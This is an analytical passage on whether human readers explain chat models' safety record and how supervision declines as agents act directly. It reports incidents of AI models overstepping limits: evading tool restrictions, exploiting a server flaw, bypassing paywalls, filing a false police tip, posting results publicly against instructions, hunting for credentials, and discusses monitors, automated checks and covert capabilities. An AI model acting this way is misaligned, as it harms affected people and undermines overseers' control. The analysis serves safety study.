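Narayanan and Kapoor's argument partly supports the one about readers, since they deny that a clean record is due to the model. But they don't attribute it to readers either. In the phishing case, the person reading the model's output is the criminal, and the defenses they recommend are email scanners and lists of dangerous links. Their claim also mainly concerns misuse. They think it applies less strongly to accidents, and they exclude overreliance on bad legal or medical advice, where they accept that studying models makes sense. Accidents and overreliance cover most of the cases in which a reader might have prevented harm.

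*AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system around it, so it is unhelpful to treat safety as always or never a property of the model. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users is a good example of a model-level risk, because the risk began with the update and ended when OpenAI withdrew it.

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), after a series of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. They write that the AI safety community has largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment, the effort to give AI systems the intended goals. They present their own view as a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists.

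Others credit the models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a public version of a document written for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". evhub would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after full reflection over what an average person would. But evhub is also very worried about future models, and so evidently does not think that good behavior now shows much about how later models will behave.

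In a November 2026 discussion, *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) is about 90% confident that current systems try to do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. RohanS also believes that AI would pose a more than 10% existential risk even if this stayed true, because of what systems might do on the few remaining inputs. Another participant, Owen Cotton-Barratt, disagrees and expects most of the danger to come from systems with consistently bad goals.

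The accident record of chat can't settle that dispute. A billion ordinary conversations can show that models behave well in ordinary conversations, which both sides accept. But few of those conversations involve the rare situations in question, and in most of them the model could only reply. Testing models' dispositions directly is also difficult. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them.

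### Flagged sessions in Claude Code

Ideally, we would separate the effect of the model from that of the reader by comparing the same model on the same work, with and without a person approving its actions. The closest comparison from real use is one that Anthropic published when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code.

Anthropic studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Harmful actions of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval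 and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Auto mode's lower share may not mean that it is safer than human review, because both figures are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't explain what triggers a flag. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and 63 in each did serious unrequested harm, so that the two were equally dangerous. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would still be 6.3% and 2.4%. This could happen if, for instance, a blocked command made a flag more likely, since only auto mode blocks commands. Flagging could also be biased the other way and hide part of auto mode's advantage. The total number of sessions in each mode would be needed to tell which is the case.

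The users differed too. Auto mode was still optional that spring, so its users had chosen it, and they may have been more experienced or doing safer work. Manual approval also did not necessarily cover every command. By June, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Some of the harm in sessions with manual approval may have come from commands that nobody saw.

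In the planted-command test, people missed 7.9 times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did, while among the flagged sessions, serious harm was 2.6 times as common with manual approval. This difference is a further hint that the two comparisons measure different things. Developers may guard their own projects better than paid testers guard a practice one, or real overreach may be harder for the automated check to detect than a planted command. Selection could also explain the difference.

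The larger problem for the argument about chat is that both groups had a safeguard, one a person and the other an automated check. The argument needs a comparison between a person and no safeguard. A group without one exists, since Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, but Anthropic gives no harm figure for those sessions. The best evidence would come from randomly assigning users to the three modes and grading every session, or at least a random sample. Running everything a model suggests in disposable copies of real systems would hurt fewer people and would measure *p* directly.

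### When nobody reads the output first

Developers' own tests provide some evidence about models without readers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal impact.

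In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. On July 18, Claude submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, and then found that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

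In a chat window, the same sentences would have been a sample answer to an exercise, and would have reached the police only if a person had decided to lie to them. So this is a clear case of an output that needed a human reader and had none. Another safeguard, an ordinary spam filter, stopped the harm anyway. The case also supports the under-reporting explanation, because neither the sender nor the recipient noticed for weeks.

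Anthropic describes most of the October cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. A model has very few chances to do this in chat, because without tools it can't, for example, get around a paywall. People could therefore chat with a model for years without harm and not learn whether it had this tendency, however carefully they read its replies.

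The rate of such behavior depends greatly on what one counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, and the filters that Anthropic puts on its generally available models were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations.

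Anthropic found far fewer cases when it searched its own records for break-ins during hacking exercises. An early search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents involving six runs. A later search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, most of which gave no occasion for an attack, found a total of seven. The rates of one in five, one in 23,500 and one in 69 million are all correct, but they come from different tasks and use different thresholds for what counts, so none of them is the value of *p* for Claude.

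Comparing models is more informative when the setting stays fixed. Anthropic built a replica of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package to a public repository. In the replica, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. No person approved the steps in either case, so the difference comes from the models. This is good evidence that a model's disposition matters and can improve, although the newer models did harm only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true of the replica.

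Blame for the original incidents is as hard to divide as credit. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet, as intended. The filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth, and auto mode would have blocked two of them. A better-behaved model would have stopped by itself. Any of these would have been enough in at least some of the cases, so a clean record in a well-protected setting is poor evidence that any one of them is reliable.

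Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to attack anything, and that is plausible. But nothing in its tests before release had suggested misconduct this serious, and it did not discover one of the incidents, a break-in in January, until August. If a developer with complete logs can overlook a break-in for that long, the public record of chat, which depends on people noticing and complaining, surely leaves out a great deal.

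### Too weak to do much harm

Outside reviewers support the explanation that chat did little harm because the models had weak capabilities. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could cause a catastrophe by misusing its access inside an organization. The company rated that risk as low, up from very low in February.

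METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR says that none of its conclusions were changed.

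If METR is right, the absence of catastrophes so far is very weak evidence that the models have good dispositions, because a badly disposed model of the same ability probably wouldn't have caused one either. It is equally weak evidence that readers prevented any.

However, the judgment doesn't apply to the everyday harms of chat. A model too weak to sabotage a company can still recommend the wrong drug dose, and is more likely to do so than a stronger model. Greater capability tends to reduce mistakes but increase the worst damage a model could do on purpose. The two parts of *p* can therefore move in opposite directions, and accidents may become rarer while the risk of something much worse grows.

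Anthropic's own case also relies on a limit to what models can do. The first of its eight claims is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately get around the company's oversight. This matters because the absence of observed misbehavior is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden it. One limitation the report lists is that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

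## Did readers disappear suddenly or by degrees?

Companies that release AI in steps, a policy called iterative deployment, expect each step to teach them how to make the next one safe. If people gradually stopped reading models' output before it took effect, developers had time to learn along the way, but if the change was sudden, years of chat may have taught them little about what came next.

### The case for releasing in steps

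OpenAI has argued for the policy at greatest length. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) recommends releasing less powerful systems first, to avoid having only "one shot to get it right" and to give people and governments time to adapt while the stakes are fairly low. Its *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) adds that laboratory tests can't reveal all the ways people will use or abuse a system. OpenAI had opened its models to outside developers in June 2020, and according to its *Language model safety and misuse*, the misuse that followed often differed from what the company had feared most.

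In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had moved from a "discontinuous" view of AI development to a "continuous" one, and it based its safety policy on the new view. In the discontinuous view, AI jumps from toy problems to changing the world, and developers can prepare only by treating today's weak systems with great caution. In the continuous view, each system is somewhat more useful than the last, and developers learn to make the next one safe by studying the current one.

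OpenAI's example of the old approach was GPT-2, a language model it initially withheld in 2019. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. OpenAI released the model in stages during 2019, which looks a lot like iterative deployment. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (thezvi) quotes an earlier version of the statement, in which OpenAI called such caution "disproportionate". OpenAI has since changed the word to "outsized".

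The main objection to the policy is that some steps are too large for lessons from earlier ones to apply. OpenAI partly concedes this, describing insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future systems. The 2025 statement also concerns how useful the systems are. Models can improve smoothly while the number of people reading their outputs falls sharply, or improve suddenly while that number falls gradually.

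### What has to carry over

Experience with one system helps make the next one safe if the next one has similar dispositions, if somebody notices the failures, and if people can undo the failures or at least withstand the harm. In chat, readers were often the ones who noticed failures, and they kept many of them from doing much harm by not acting on the faulty output.

A model's dispositions can change between steps. For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work alone for long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction in their working environment, but this one often kept trying. It once spent an hour finding a way past a restriction so it could post its results on a public site, although it had been told to post them only internally. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behavior.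 The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

OpenAI considers this a success for iterative deployment, which is partly right. Experience with earlier models had not prepared the company for the new one's persistence, and experience with chat would have prepared it even less. The damage stayed small because few people were using the model and OpenAI was monitoring them. A deployment step can therefore be small either because the new system behaves like the old one or because few people are exposed to it. Limiting exposure helps even when the new system behaves unexpectedly, as long as someone is watching.

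In chat, users did much of the monitoring. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT answers flagged by users as incorrect were a main source of data for making GPT-4 more factual. When software runs the outputs, there may be nobody to flag them, so developers need other ways to find failures. OpenAI's new monitor checks a model's whole sequence of actions, because the sequence can be unacceptable even when each step seems acceptable. In a test limited to a small set of replayed situations where someone had already noticed the model misbehaving, OpenAI's new safeguards caught considerably more failures than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

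Developers can also pay people to look for failures. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to test auto mode's automated check. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed. This kind of testing can replace some of the reports users once made, but not all. The owner of the plumbing firm would notice that an agent had archived the wrong customers, even though the agent had broken no rule that a monitor could check.

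Failures are harder to undo once outputs take effect directly. A company can withdraw a model within days, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, but that doesn't reverse what the model has already done. OpenAI quickly took down the unauthorized post, which described a better way to train a small language model, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in a public competition cited it. Nobody was harmed, but a leaked password could have spread the same way.

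Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its customers' tool calls were irreversible, or about 8,000 of the 998,481 calls it sampled. Users presumably wanted most of these actions. But agents act many times in a row, and if irreversible actions occurred at random, a run of 50 actions would have about a one in three chance of including at least one. They probably cluster instead, so that many coding runs contain none while an agent that answers customers' emails takes many.

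### Overnight changes

The effect of a model can change suddenly even if the model stays the same. Suppose the owner of the plumbing firm connects an assistant to the company's bank account. A mistake about an invoice, which before would have produced a wrong sentence, can now cause a wrong payment.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracked the spread of such connections using 177,436 public tools built to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. A language model sorted the tools into those for reading data, for reasoning and for acting. Tools for acting rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of software packages with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Downloads don't show whether people used the tools, and many of the people who installed them were probably developers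 trying things out.

By the end, about half of the downloads were of general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser. Adding one of these is a larger step than adding a tool that only sends invoices, which gives the agent one new ability that its owner can test. An agent with a browser can do nearly everything a person can do on a website, so nobody can list its new abilities in advance.

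Changing a default can affect far more people at once. For example, auto mode became the default in Claude Code on August 14, 2026. About five months earlier, it was an optional preview that Anthropic recommended using in isolated environments.

The change was less abrupt than the date suggests, because many users had already stopped approving each action. By June, according to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Nearly half of command-line users already had rules that let shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

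While it is on, auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, so a user who moved to it from a mode with no checks gained an automated check. Users who had been reading the prompts carefully lost the most, though they could switch back.

An agent working unattended can still be prevented from taking actions that need a person's approval. On November 6, 2026, Anthropic added a setting under which Claude Code refuses any action that would have waited for approval, then continues with the rest of its work. Like advice in a chat window, such an action has no effect if nobody responds. The agent may therefore leave a job unfinished.

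### Gradual changes

Anthropic's early 2026 study of agent autonomy supports the view that readers disappeared more gradually. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, which requires no manual approval, in roughly 20% of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The rate rose smoothly, which suggests that people came to trust the agent as they used it.

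However, the study covered only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, and it appeared five months later. A person needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 in that time. Those who did were very heavy users, and some may have been more willing than other users to auto-approve from the beginning.

The longest uninterrupted turns also lengthened gradually. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. The length of a typical turn hardly changed.

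Anthropic points out that the longest runs grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model. It concludes that models could already have worked more independently than users allowed. This is good evidence that people were withdrawing gradually. But if the slow growth of users' trust was holding agents back, a new default could suddenly give agents much of that unused autonomy, even without a better model.

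Most agents built by Anthropic's customers still seemed to have some supervision. About 73% of the sampled tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes mislabeled calls as having human involvement. But customers may have reviewed some work later, where Anthropic couldn't observe it. Supervision was less common on harder work, with a person appearing to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

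*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) has more recent figures, up to June 11, 2026. It compares the use of ChatGPT with that of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work.

| Accounts | Users who had used Codex in the past 28 days | Share of text output that came from Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organizations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
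| OpenAI's own staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

Most people were therefore still chatting, while in organizations most of the output came from an agent. ChatGPT and Codex also overlap. In the last week of the data, 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one tool, and about 40% of Codex turns used none.

As with code review, a person can stop being an effective reader because there is too much to read. In June 2026, the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much output as in November 2025. More than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, over 70% of users in May gave Codex a task that would take a person more than an hour.

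The sudden and gradual accounts are compatible. Each user may go from approving everything to approving nothing in one afternoon, but if users do this on different days over two years, the average changes smoothly. The average matters most to developers, since failures among the first users can teach them how to protect the rest. Individual users have less opportunity to learn before they switch. Changing a default also removes some of the developers' advantage, because many users then switch on the same day.

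### Five roles for the user

The five-role scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* helps identify the stages between reading everything and reading nothing. The table applies the roles to the plumbing firm's payment reminders.

| User's role | What the owner still does |
|---|---|
| Operator | Decides what is needed, asks for a draft, and sends the letters |
| Collaborator | Divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it |
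| Consultant | Answers the agent's questions about tone and about which customers to spare |
| Approver | Supplies a password and approves the sending |
| Observer | Can read a log of what the agent did and switch it off |

As the owner moves down the table, the agent does more of the planning, so by the approval stage the owner may be judging letters for a list of customers they have never checked. In the paper's account, the designer chooses the level, and the model's ability doesn't determine it. A very capable agent can still consult its user at every turn, so better models don't by themselves force people into the observer's role.

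Claude Code's settings fit the scale only roughly. Auto mode mostly makes the user an approver, because it returns to manual prompts after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Bypassing all prompts makes the user closer to an observer, although the user can still interrupt and give new instructions. The scale also covers only when a product involves its user and doesn't measure how closely the user looks.

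*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used these levels to classify 30 products from public information, without testing them. Chat assistants such as Claude and Gemini mostly ranged from the operator's level to the consultant's. Browser agents were at the approver's and observer's levels, and some gave users no easy way to step in once the agent had started. Business agents often changed level abruptly when they were switched on. People made most of the decisions while setting one up, but afterwards a new email or a changed record could start it with nobody present.

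Some products cover most of the scale, from answering questions to acting on websites, in a single chat box. Staufer and colleagues warn that users of such products may not realize which requests will have real consequences. Those who don't can go from reading the model's output before it has any effect to merely watching the model act, within two messages.

### Software as a rehearsal for other work

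Programmers have done most of the experimenting with agents. Software accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. In Stein's data, packages mainly for software and IT made up 90% of downloads. Software is therefore the main source of lessons for using agents in hospitals, banks and power companies.

Some of those lessons should carry over to other deployments. For example, Anthropic's record of its own agents' misbehavior describes an agent that failed to log in to a service and started searching for other credentials without asking. Knowing that an agent tends to work around obstacles this way is useful wherever it is used next.

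The amount of harm a mistake does is less likely to carry over from software to other fields. Suppose an agent gets one action in 10,000 wrong. If the action changes a program's code, a developer may be able to restore the earlier version in ten minutes. If it is a drug order, one patient in 10,000 gets the wrong drug. Although the error rate is the same, only the software company can comfortably learn from its errors as they happen.

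Feedback is also slower outside software. A program can fail a test within seconds, while a bad treatment may take weeks to show and a bad loan years. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort, which could slow the growth of trust. People would then keep supervising agents for longer in the fields where mistakes matter most. But people are also tempted to skip tedious checks, so slower feedback could equally let misplaced trust last longer.

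So far, these fields have adopted agents cautiously. Stein found medical tools that process images but none that authorize prescriptions, although hospitals may have private tools that Stein could not observe. Finance is moving faster. Stein found more tools for acting in high-stakes financial jobs than the general pattern would predict, including tools for sending cryptocurrency, which is harder to recover than an ordinary payment.

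Some mistakes in software work are also hard to undo. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside a project without a check because version control keeps the earlier versions. It checks most other commands because they can affect things that version control doesn't cover. Anthropic's incident record includes an attempt to change the structure of a live database and the upload of an engineer's login token. Anthropic found that operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, grew from 14% of Claude Code sessions in October 2025 to 21% in April 2026. These sessions are better preparation for other fields than writing code is, because their mistakes are harder to undo.

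Other fields can also add some of the safeguards that make mistakes in code easier to catch or undo. A bank can hold a large transfer for a day, and a hospital can have a pharmacist release each order. An agent that balances a power grid from second to second can't wait for such checks, so its operators would have to rely on simulations and on fixed limits to what it can change.
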